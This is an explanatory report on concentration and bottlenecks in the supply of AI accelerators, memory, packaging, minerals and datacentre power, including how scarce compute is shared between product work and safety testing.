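# Supplier concentration and supply constraints in AI chips, datacentres and safety testing

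## What frontier AI is built and tested with

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day. Companies train and run them on AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, and a large datacentre can link hundreds of thousands of these chips to work as one computer. Very few firms can make the chips or their parts. Similarly few outside bodies test the finished models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and these testers need their own computing capacity as well as the developer's permission. Supply therefore affects both how fast developers can build stronger models and how much computing remains for making those models less dangerous.

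### From a design to a finished accelerator

None of the leading designers of accelerators owns a factory that can make them. Nvidia and AMD design graphics processing units (GPUs) and sell them to outside customers, while Google designs its TPU and Amazon its Trainium mainly for their own datacentres. *Methodology*, which explains the chip estimates of the research institute Epoch AI, names Broadcom as Google's long-standing partner on the TPU and lists Marvell and Alchip among the firms that support Amazon.

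The design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For frontier accelerators the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan, though Samsung and Intel compete with it. TSMC forms the circuits on 12-inch silicon discs called logic wafers, then cuts each wafer into dozens of usable dies, the pieces that do the calculating. Today's accelerators are made with its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes. These names refer to generations of manufacturing technology and no longer correspond to the size of any part of the chip. Smartphone and PC chips are made with the same processes, so accelerator designers have to bid against phone makers for wafers.

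A logic die can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, solves this with stacks of memory chips placed beside the die. The amount on each accelerator has grown quickly, from 141 gigabytes on Nvidia's H200 to 288 on its later B300, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports that a gigabyte of HBM needs three times the wafer capacity of a gigabyte of conventional memory.

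Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon containing many very short wires. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. TSMC also does most of this work, and mistakes are expensive because a failed package means scrapping the logic dies and memory inside it.

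### From the server to the test

Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Dell mount finished accelerators on boards with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and much of the trade is now in whole racks. The *Business* chapter of NVIDIA's annual report describes a liquid-cooled Blackwell system that connects 72 GPUs to 36 of the company's own central processors. Such a rack is about the size of a large refrigerator and can weigh more than a pick-up truck. The IEA estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that by 2027 one rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

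The racks need a datacentre, which includes network switches, storage, cooling, power delivery, a building and land. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* leaves all of these out of its estimates of chip costs. The datacentre also needs a connection to the electricity grid or generators on the site. The biggest owners are the hyperscalers, companies that run cloud datacentres at the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Newer firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which the IEA calls neo-clouds, specialise in renting out accelerators.

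A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, usually contracts with one or more of these owners for computing. As of late 2026, the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Google also designs accelerators and owns datacentres, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI get most of their capacity from other companies, some of which sell competing AI models.

Third-party evaluators are at the end of the supply chain. These are bodies outside the developer that test models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, such as METR, a non-profit in California, and the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government. They buy few chips, but every test they run on a model needs accelerators, whoever owns them, so shortages earlier in the chain affect evaluators too.

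### Weeks for a chip, years for a factory

Suppose an accelerator ships to its customer on 1 December 2026. By Epoch AI's estimate, TSMC made its logic about 16 weeks before that date, in mid-August, and packaged it about eight weeks before, in early October. The HBM had to be on hand when packaging began, so the designer must have secured it by then.

Epoch AI consistently gives eight weeks for packaging, but its figures for logic differ. Its *FAQ* gives 12 weeks, while its methodology gives 10 because it counts from the completed wafer. Testing and cutting then take one to four weeks before packaging starts. A fair estimate from these figures is two and a half to four months, depending on the chip.

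Supply takes far longer to add than to use. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors how long it takes to build a factory in *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and how long it takes to develop a new manufacturing process in *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The April report on energy and AI covers electrical equipment and waiting times, and the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) compares building grids with building what connects to them.

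| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging an accelerator, up to shipment | about 8 weeks | Epoch AI |
| Making its logic, up to shipment | about 16 weeks | Epoch AI |
| Building a datacentre | 1–3 years | IEA |
| Waiting for a transformer | 2–3 years | IEA |
| Building a chip factory, then raising it to full output | 2–3 years, then 1–2 more | TSMC |
| Waiting for a gas turbine | about 5 years | IEA |
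| Developing a new chip process and bringing it to volume | 5–7 years | TSMC |
| Waiting for a grid connection | up to 5–10 years in many places | IEA |
| Planning and building new grid lines | 5–15 years | IEA |

A buyer who wants more accelerators next spring can therefore only compete for places on existing production lines. TSMC can increase their output somewhat, and is converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work, moving capacity between generations and getting more wafers from its existing factories. By Wei's figures, a new factory that TSMC began in December 2026 would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. In April 2026 TSMC had already finished building its second Arizona factory, but it expected volume production there only in the second half of 2027.

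A datacentre can take a third as long to build as the power lines that supply it, or even less, so a company may own the building and the chips but have no electricity for them. Some developers generate their own power on site by burning gas, but the IEA doubts that this is always faster, given the wait for turbines.

### Concentration, scarcity and dependence

Concentration is the degree to which a market's supply comes from few firms or countries. A concentrated market isn't necessarily short of supply. In 2023 buyers were desperate for Nvidia's H100 accelerator, whose logic came from a single foundry, TSMC. But SemiAnalysis reported in *AI Capacity Constraints* that TSMC was using less than 70% of its 5-nanometre capacity, because demand for PCs and phones had slumped, and that Nvidia had no trouble getting wafers. Nvidia even ordered wafers early and stored them at TSMC until they could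 be packaged. Three years later TSMC has very little spare capacity on its leading-edge lines, and since the supplier is the same, a change in concentration can't be the reason.

An input is scarce when buyers want more of it than suppliers can deliver in time, which can happen even when there are many suppliers. Several manufacturers make power transformers, for example, but waiting times and prices almost doubled in the four years after 2021, according to the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*. Some buyers reserve factory slots before their projects are approved, and analysts cited in The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines as data centres strain* suspect that others place the same order with several suppliers at once. If so, the shortage is real but smaller than the order books suggest, and outsiders can't tell how much smaller.

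When a product needs several inputs, usually only one of them limits output at any moment. If a month's supply of logic chips is enough for 100,000 accelerators, packaging for 90,000 and HBM for 70,000, the industry can finish only 70,000, and an extra packaging line would not raise that number. HBM is then the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets the total. In practice, the binding constraint has changed from year to year.

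A buyer is dependent on a supplier when it cannot replace that supplier within the time that matters. This can happen even in a market with many sellers, so the number of sellers is a poor guide to any one buyer's position. Nvidia's systems, for example, are available from virtually every major cloud company, so a small developer can compare offers. Suppose it picks one cloud for a good price, moves its data there and rewrites its software for that cloud's own accelerator. If the cloud later closes the account, moving to another might take three months, but the developer has customers to serve that afternoon. With a year's notice, it would hardly be dependent at all.

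The distinction also matters for remedies, because fixing one problem can leave another unchanged or make it worse. A big TSMC expansion would ease a wafer shortage but increase the world's reliance on TSMC. A new accelerator designer would give buyers another seller, but the total number of accelerators might not rise if the designer had to buy HBM from the same memory makers.

### One stock of chips, three uses

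A developer has three main uses for the computing it owns or rents. It runs finished models to answer customers' requests. It does capability research, which covers training new models and the many smaller experiments that come before a training run. It also does safety research, which covers alignment (getting a model to do what its makers intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside it) and tests for dangerous behaviour.

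Training, serving customers and safety research can all run on the same accelerators. Safety work has no special chip, so an alignment experiment uses accelerator time that could otherwise go to paying customers. That time is not fully interchangeable, however. Customers expect an answer within seconds and are more active at some times of day than others, which leaves quiet hours that small experiments can fill. A large training run cannot rely on those hours because it needs thousands of closely linked chips for weeks. Some safety work can also use the quiet hours, but interpretability research on a frontier model requires enough accelerators to hold the whole model while researchers examine its internals.

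Serving customers, capability research and safety research compete more sharply for chips when chips are scarce. An extra hour of safety research on idle chips costs a developer little more than the electricity. When customers are waiting, the developer also loses what they would have paid for that hour, and the lead times described above mean it cannot get more chips within a few weeks. Serving customers brings in money now, and capability research may bring in money later. Safety research usually has a weaker commercial case, so it is likely to get less chip time in a shortage unless managers reserve capacity for it or the law requires them to.

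The growing use of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, increases competition for computing. The IEA notes that agentic and reasoning tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. Customers who switch to agents therefore each need far more computing. Testers do too, because testing an agent properly requires running it through long tasks many times.

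The uses of compute overlap. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes companies more willing to buy it, and a test of hacking skill helps both people trying to improve that skill and people worried about it. Any figure for the share of compute that goes to safety therefore depends on how the developer classifies such work.

### What safety testing needs

Evaluators need access to a model to test it for danger. They may get only the access an ordinary customer has, a version without the usual safeguards, or, in rare cases, the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. If the weights are secret, only the developer can grant more access than it sells to the public, so evaluators depend on a single supplier more clearly here than anywhere else in the supply chain.

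The tests also use compute. Evaluators who query a model through the developer's service use the developer's accelerators, while those who examine the weights directly need suitable machines of their own. Tests of hacking or escape attempts also need isolated environments, such as a copy of a company network with no connection to the real internet, so that the model can attempt harmful actions without hurting anybody. A few tests need specialist facilities. Testing whether a model's advice helps novices with laboratory work requires novices working in a laboratory, and work that touches on nuclear weapons may need rooms and computers approved for secret material.

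Building and testing frontier AI depends on skilled people, who are perhaps the hardest input to increase quickly. A good evaluator of biological risk has to know some virology and how to draw out a model's capabilities. Few people know both, and AI developers, who also want to hire them, can usually pay more.

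## How few suppliers there are at each step

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). To calculate it, take each supplier's share of the market in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market of many tiny firms scores close to 0, and a market with a single supplier scores 100², or 10,000. Squaring the market shares makes large firms count for much more than small ones. A firm with half the market adds 2,500 points, while ten firms with 5% each add 250 between them.

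In 2025 SK Hynix had about 57% of the HBM market, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%. Squaring and adding these shares gives an index of 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. For HBM that is about 2.4, fewer than the actual three because SK Hynix is so much bigger than the others. TSMC does roughly 90% of advanced packaging, which contributes 8,100 points and corresponds to about 1.2 equal firms. How the rest is divided barely affects the index, which would rise only to 8,200 if a single rival had the other 10%.

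### One scale from minerals to models

Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, scored each layer of the AI supply chain on this index, from refined minerals to finished models (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The market shares came from official statistics, industry bodies and commercial market trackers. Each score is a minimum because it adds up the squared shares of only those suppliers named individually in the source.

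Each figure also has one of four labels for how directly it was observed. "Measured" means an official count, such as the US Geological Survey's figures for gallium, and "derived" means a figure calculated from such counts. "Modeled" means a documented estimate, such as an industry body's shares for cobalt refining. "Proxy" means a stand-in, such as cloud revenue used in place of installed computing capacity.

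These are the main results as of July 2026, with the equivalent number of equal suppliers added:

| Step | What the shares count | Largest share | HHI | Equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | Use through OpenRouter, by provider | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | Revenue, by firm | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| HBM | Sales, by firm | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | CoWoS, by firm | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
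| Gallium | Output, by country | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography | Machines, by firm | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on wafers. Refiners recover the metal gallium as a by-product of making alumina, the raw material for aluminium.

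US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Model usage and cloud fall below that line, and everything else in the table is far above it. Akimitsu concludes that concentration is highest upstream, near the raw materials, and lowest downstream, near the final user, where regulators and the public focus most.

The results for chips are credible, since Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) names the same chokepoints: TSMC, the three HBM makers and ASML. The packaging score, however, depends partly on how the market is defined. It covers only CoWoS and would probably be lower if it included Intel's and Samsung's methods.

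The figure for models is much less reliable, because OpenRouter's data leaves out people who use a chatbot directly and companies that buy straight from a developer. Chinese developers had about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026, which suggests that its users are unusual. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's revised share prospectus names only Google and OpenAI as its primary competitors among frontier developers. If those three firms had equal shares of the market, their concentration score would be 3,333, not far below the score for HBM.

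The cloud figure is also a proxy, because cloud revenue includes ordinary storage and web hosting. Epoch AI counted accelerators instead and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If the five owned equal shares, they would add only about 1,000 points to the concentration index, so the 71% share is compatible with Akimitsu's 1,410, but the trend is towards more concentration.

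Part of the rise in concentration from models to minerals comes from a change of unit. Akimitsu counts firms for memory and packaging but countries for minerals, so all of China's gallium producers count as one supplier. If HBM makers were grouped by home country, South Korea would have 79% and the United States 21%, for an index of about 6,700. Akimitsu's country index for frontier models was 5,539 in 2026, based on only 23 models released by July, whereas the index by developer has stayed near 500. Models and memory therefore look fairly similar when grouped by country. The rise is also uneven, since copper mining has an index of 1,206, about the same as model usage.

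### Counting relationships instead of sales

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) studied concentration through the links between companies. They ran monthly searches on 36 model developers and collected more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract the business relationships in each document. When they checked 50 of these relationships by hand, 45 were correct in every detail they examined, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the other four.

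The index measures concentration using each company's share of reported relationships. Computing and hardware was the most concentrated part of the network, scoring 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 540 on the usual scale of 0 to 10,000. About 18 companies with equal shares would produce the same score, though this part of the network has 740 companies. Models came next, equivalent to about 28 companies with equal shares. TSMC ranked furthest upstream among companies with enough links to rank.

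This supports Akimitsu's view that hardware is more concentrated than models, but the two sets of scores are not comparable. A small partnership and a contract worth billions each count as one link. ASML sells an irreplaceable machine to a handful of customers, so it has few links and adds little to an index of this kind. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that weighting companies by revenue would probably show higher concentration. They conclude that concentration is rising because the top tenth of companies hold a growing share of the links. But they also report a rise in the equivalent number of equal companies, which suggests that concentration is falling.

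### Nvidia's share depends on the measure

Akimitsu gives one firm, evidently Nvidia, 86% of the market for AI accelerators, citing only "analyst estimates". Epoch AI's overview puts Nvidia at about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 and just over 66% of the computing power in use. Both sources could be roughly right, because Nvidia's share depends on what one counts.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains how it estimates shipments by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It converts each chip's computing power into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak speed on paper with that of Nvidia's H100. Adding up Epoch AI's entries for the first nine months of 2024 gives these shares:

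| What one counts | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Chips | 44% |
| Computing power | 61% |
| Spending | 78% |
| Spending, without chips that Google and Amazon design | 87% |

Nvidia's chips are more powerful than the average accelerator and cost far more. Measuring by spending also overstates Nvidia's share, because Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at the full market price but Google's TPUs at what Google pays Broadcom, and it has no price for Amazon's older chips. The figure in the last row is close to Akimitsu's 86%, so the analysts may have counted only chips for sale to outside buyers, though Akimitsu doesn't say.

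Whether Google and Amazon are counted as suppliers has a large effect on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025, in H100-equivalents, as 2.96 million for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. The HHI is about 4,800 with all five firms included, close to that of a market split equally between two firms, and about 8,000 without Google and Amazon.

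It is not obvious whether a measure of supplier concentration should count Google's TPUs. A start-up that wants to own accelerators may have little use for a chip that Google keeps in its own datacentres. But Google would need many more Nvidia chips if it had no TPUs. Epoch AI found that TPUs made Google the largest owner of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

The case for leaving TPUs out had weakened by late 2026. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive saying the company delivered TPUs in high volume to Google and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents, about twice Google's figure from three quarters earlier. But new AI computing capacity worldwide also doubles roughly every nine months, so Google's share may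 not have changed much.

Nvidia's power over its customers depends on more than its market share. Even a dominant firm may have to bargain with large buyers that have a credible alternative. SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia systems before it had deployed a single TPU, because it could threaten to switch. Only a few customers are big enough to make that threat, and Nvidia's prices remain far above its production costs. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 accelerator costs about $6,400 to make, while Nvidia's chief executive said that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000.

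### A higher price or no supply at all

A dominant supplier can harm its customers by charging more or by not supplying them. Akimitsu argues that the upstream danger is mostly the loss of supply, and the argument depends on an input's cost share. If a product needs a quantity x of an input with price p, and costs C in total to make, the input's cost share is θ = px/C. For a small price change,

percentage change in the product's cost = θ × percentage change in the input's price.

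If an input makes up half of a product's cost, any percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by half that percentage. As the input's share of the cost, θ, approaches zero, even a huge price rise barely changes the product's cost, but the manufacturer still cannot make the product without the input.

If gallium made up 0.01% of a product's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would make the product only 0.09% more expensive. But Akimitsu reports that China produced about 99% of the world's 909 tonnes of primary gallium in 2025, and the remaining nine tonnes or so came from Russia and Japan. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China then rose sharply.

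Because gallium is a tiny share of their costs, chipmakers can also afford to outbid most other users for stocks, scrap and non-Chinese output, which gives them some protection that Akimitsu does not discuss. The logic in an accelerator is made of silicon. The electronics industry uses gallium mainly in compound chips, for example in power supplies and optical links, so a cutoff would probably affect the equipment around the accelerators first.

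Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. If the errors in its component estimates all pushed the share in the same direction, the 2025 figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%. At 63%, a 20% increase in the price of HBM raises a chip's component cost by nearly 13%. Some of the growth in HBM's share comes from chips carrying more memory, but that also means further price rises add more to the cost of each chip.

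How much a rise in the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) adds to a chip's price depends on whether the chip's designer keeps its profit margin. The 288 gigabytes of HBM on Nvidia's B300 cost about $4,300 at $15 per gigabyte, within Epoch AI's usual range of $10 to $20. Epoch AI puts the chip's selling price at $38,000 to $49,000. If the price of HBM doubled and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, buyers would pay about 10% more. If Nvidia kept its gross margin at about 75%, it would have to raise the price by four times the extra cost, which is roughly $17,000 or about 40%.

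Akimitsu's argument therefore fits minerals much better than memory, where a supplier can seriously harm buyers just by raising prices. Even so, HBM buyers seem at least as worried about getting enough memory as about its price. Epoch AI reports that major customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines, which would make little sense if they could buy all the memory they wanted at a higher price.

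### Taiwan and the new factories abroad

Taiwan makes most of the world's leading-edge logic chips. Akimitsu puts its share of manufacturing capacity for them at 92% in 2025, but that figure comes from a 2021 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. TSMC had no working leading-edge factory in the United States at the time, so 92% is best read as a starting point for estimating the current share.

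Anthropic tells investors in its revised prospectus that most of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity is in Taiwan, primarily at TSMC, according to Financial Express. The company gives no percentage. It says efforts to build enough capacity elsewhere, including in the United States, are at an early stage and may not materially reduce the risk in the foreseeable future. This warning matches what TSMC has built so far, although companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus.

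TSMC's first Arizona factory has made chips of the 5-nanometre generation since late 2024. The second is built but not yet in volume production. TSMC's first factory in Japan makes older types of chip, mainly for cars and image sensors, and does not add to the supply of frontier accelerators. Arizona wafers have had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, so a blockade of the island could stop accelerator production even if the American factories kept running.

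Taiwan's share has probably fallen since 2021, though these sources don't give a figure for the drop. The index would remain very high even after a large drop, because Taiwan alone contributes 8,464 points at a 92% share and would still contribute 6,400 at 80%.

New TSMC factories do not increase the number of suppliers. A factory in Arizona would help after an earthquake in Taiwan if someone could package its chips, but it would not help if TSMC's newest process had a serious flaw.

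### Why governments use subsidies more than merger law

Merger law can stop a concentrated market from becoming more concentrated. When two firms merge, the HHI rises by twice the product of their shares. If Samsung and Micron combined their HBM businesses, it would rise by 2 × 22 × 21 = 924 points, to 5,098. US agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the HHI above 1,800, so they would have strong grounds to oppose this one.

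Antitrust law cannot create a fourth HBM maker or a second supplier of EUV machines. The basic difficulty is that most of these markets have no merger to block. Akimitsu says that antitrust law cannot reach the most concentrated layers because they are in foreign or state hands. This is true of China's mineral refineries, but it goes too far for chips, because competition authorities review deals that involve foreign companies with customers in their markets. In 2022, for example, Nvidia gave up its purchase of the British chip designer Arm after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block it.

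Governments have turned instead to export controls and industrial policy, meaning support for particular industries. Akimitsu's best evidence that industrial policy could work comes from comparing where minerals lie with where companies process them. For graphite, the country index is 1,833 for reserves in the ground, 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing. Geology cannot explain most of the concentration in processing, so other countries could in principle build their own processing plants.

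Private companies rarely set up alternative supply by themselves, because an established producer can cut its price until the newcomer fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. Chinese refiners also have two decades of experience that a new plant would lack. Akimitsu suggests that governments guarantee purchases or a minimum price, which would let a newcomer borrow money and survive a price war. Where no alternative supply is possible soon, the paper recommends stockpiles.

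Gallium should be among the easier materials to find new suppliers for. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it, and they could add recovery equipment without opening a new mine. Akimitsu cites a 2016 assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production.

The historical record is encouraging but mixed. South Korea's subsidies for heavy industry and chemicals increased output for decades after they ended, but recent estimates of the benefit to whole economies are fairly modest. Successful programmes may also be studied more than failed ones.

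Chip supply is harder to diversify because a leading-edge factory costs many billions of dollars and needs skills that few companies have. The United States has subsidised TSMC's factories in Arizona, which addresses the concentration of production in Taiwan but not TSMC's own share. To reduce that share, a government has to support a competitor, as the United States did in 2025 when it took a stake of about 10% in Intel. In November 2026, Epoch AI still found that TSMC made nearly all leading-edge AI chips.

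## Which component limits chip production

Whichever of logic, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) runs out first limits the output of accelerators. The number of chips the industry can finish is therefore

N = min(L/l, P/p, M/m)

where L, P and M are the supplies of logic wafers, packaging wafers and HBM, and l, p and m are the amounts that each finished chip uses up. The smallest ratio is the binding constraint. The amounts include what is lost in failed packages: if 5% fail, a chip with 288 gigabytes of HBM uses up about 303. The rule covers finished chips only, and a datacentre may still lack the power to run them.

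A new chip design can change which component limits production, even if no supplier changes its output. Suppose memory makers deliver 288 million gigabytes in a quarter and every other component is plentiful. Ignoring waste, that is enough for about 2.04 million of Nvidia's H200s, which need 141 gigabytes each, but only 1 million B300s, which need 288. Total computing power would not halve, because a B300 is rated for more than twice as much arithmetic per second. But each new generation needs more memory than the last. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expect Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to need about four times as much as the B300, so the same supply would be enough for only about 250,000 chips.

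Industry totals can also hide shortages at individual designers. Suppose one designer holds logic for 60,000 chips and memory for 40,000, while a second holds logic for 40,000 and memory for 60,000. Together they have enough of both for 100,000 chips, but unless they trade they can finish only 80,000, because the first is short of memory and the second is short of logic.

### How Epoch AI estimates each input

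Suppliers publish little about their capacity, so Epoch AI estimated how much of it AI chips use from chip sales. It started with its estimates of how many accelerators Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon sold in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It then added unsold chips, including 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H20s that US export restrictions left without buyers in April 2025. Because factories use packaging and memory before a chip is sold, it counted most of these inputs for a chip sold in the second quarter as first-quarter use. Finally, it multiplied the number of chips by the inputs each one needs to get total consumption, and divided that by supply to get the four designers' share.

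The supply figures are estimates too. For logic, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre wafers by a price of about $17,500 to $20,000 per wafer, then assumed TSMC has 90% of world capacity. For HBM, it relied mainly on Micron's figures for the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI took analysts' figures for the end of each year and drew a straight line between them.

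Many of these numbers are uncertain, so Epoch AI gave them ranges and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value from each range and recalculates the shares. The middle result is the estimate, and the spread of results shows how far off it could be. The annual estimates seem fairly reliable. Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 is close to JP Morgan's 192,000, although the two may rely on some of the same industry rumours. Quarterly estimates are less reliable because a timing error of a few weeks can put many chips in the wrong quarter.

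By this method the four designers used about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 10% of advanced logic. Epoch AI also published a shorter analysis with over 90% for CoWoS and about 12% for logic, and in May 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the designers still took 80–85% of CoWoS after TSMC's expansion. These CoWoS figures mostly describe different periods:

- The 80–85% fits the last three quarters of 2025, when the shares were 83%, 86% and 84%.
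- The 87% is for the whole calendar year, including a first quarter at 99%.
- The figure of over 90% is for chips shipped in 2025, which TSMC packaged between about November 2024 and November 2025. This window includes the last weeks of 2024, when packaging was very tight, and leaves out the last weeks of 2025, when it was looser.

Applying the quarterly shares to that earlier period gives about 89%. Timing therefore explains roughly two percentage points of the difference, and the rest probably comes from how the two analyses count unfinished chips. The logic figures are 12% of about 3.4 million wafers and 10% of about 3.8 million, so both come to around 400,000 wafers.

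The better evidence of a shortage of HBM or CoWoS in 2025 is how little was left over and whether buyers were waiting for more. AI chip designers' high share of both does not prove a shortage, because hardly anyone else had a use for them and the designers would have taken most of the supply even in a glut.

### From packaging to memory

The quarterly estimates show the shortage moving from packaging to memory:

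| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging limited chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a month at the end of 2025. This eased the shortage more for some versions of CoWoS than for others. CoWoS-S uses a single large silicon interposer, while CoWoS-L connects the dies through small silicon bridges and can hold more dies. Epoch AI cites industry reports that stocks of CoWoS-S were building up by mid-2025, while CoWoS-L, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips need, remained in short supply.

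Part of the early jump in the HBM column came from the loss of Chinese buyers, not from growth in American demand. Chinese companies stockpiled memory before US export controls took effect at the end of December 2024, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month. Once the controls had closed the Chinese market, the four American designers' share rose by 21 points in one quarter, but their spending on HBM rose only about 15%, from roughly $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion. By the end of 2025 their spending had almost doubled, to nearly $11 billion a quarter, because they were making more chips and the new ones carried more memory.

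Nvidia got most of the extra supply, and its share of the world's HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025. Some of this memory went into Nvidia's inventory rather than straight into chips, which is one reason to treat the 97% figure for the last quarter with caution. Companies that expect a shortage buy early, which makes the shortage worse for other buyers.

### Why logic was easier to get

Advanced logic was also in heavy use in 2025, but AI companies could get more of it without waiting for a new factory. If they use a share s of a fixed supply, the most they can add by outbidding every other buyer is

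(1 − s)/s

as a proportion of what they already use. This gives very different results for the three inputs:

| Input and period | AI's share | Most AI could add by outbidding others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm and 5 nm logic, 2025 | 10% | 900% |
| CoWoS, Q4 2025 | 84% | 19% |
| HBM, Q4 2025 | 97% | 3% |
| 3 nm logic, 2026 | just under 60% | about 70% |
| 3 nm logic, 2027 (forecast) | 86% | 16% |

In 2025, AI chip designers could have doubled their logic supply if phone, PC and other chip companies had given up a ninth of theirs. The designers could also have afforded to pay more for it. Epoch AI estimates that logic makes up only 13–14% of an AI chip's component cost, so a 20% rise in wafer prices would increase that cost by less than 3%. Phone makers whose customers were already hesitating over prices would have found it harder to match that increase.

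The last two rows come from Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis and are not directly comparable with the first, because they cover only 3-nanometre wafers and include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI systems as well as accelerators. They still show that the room to outbid other buyers is shrinking fast. Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all moving to 3-nanometre accelerators at about the same time, and SemiAnalysis expected TSMC's 3-nanometre lines to run above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026.

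In an early 2026 earnings call quoted by Stratechery, TSMC's C.C. Wei said cloud companies had told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", because they had arranged their power supply years before. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once capacity reaches its target. In April 2026 it made an exception for its 3-nanometre process and announced new factories in Taiwan, the United States and Japan, according to UDN's *供不應求 台積電3奈米全球大擴產 衝刺先進封裝*.

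Smartphone production remains the main source of wafers that could be switched to AI chips. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 to AI would be enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. But each accelerator needs 288 gigabytes of HBM, so together they would need about 200 million gigabytes, or nearly 5% of the year's HBM demand by SemiAnalysis's own figures. Memory makers are already sold out, so many of the extra dies would have to wait for HBM.

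TSMC may not divide its capacity purely by price. Wei said in April that TSMC does not pick or favour customers even when supply is tight, but Chiam and colleagues say AI customers get clear priority over consumer electronics. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reports that accelerators get the same priority in packaging. TSMC's smartphone revenue still rose 10% between the second and third quarters of 2026, though its other sales grew faster, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

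### Memory in late 2026

Memory is the component most likely to be limiting chip production as of late 2026, followed closely by 3-nanometre logic. SK Hynix says that demand for its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is twice what it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). The company also said in October that its HBM and ordinary memory (DRAM) were "effectively sold out" through 2029. But that claim includes sales still under discussion, and signed long-term contracts with 14 customers cover just over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026).

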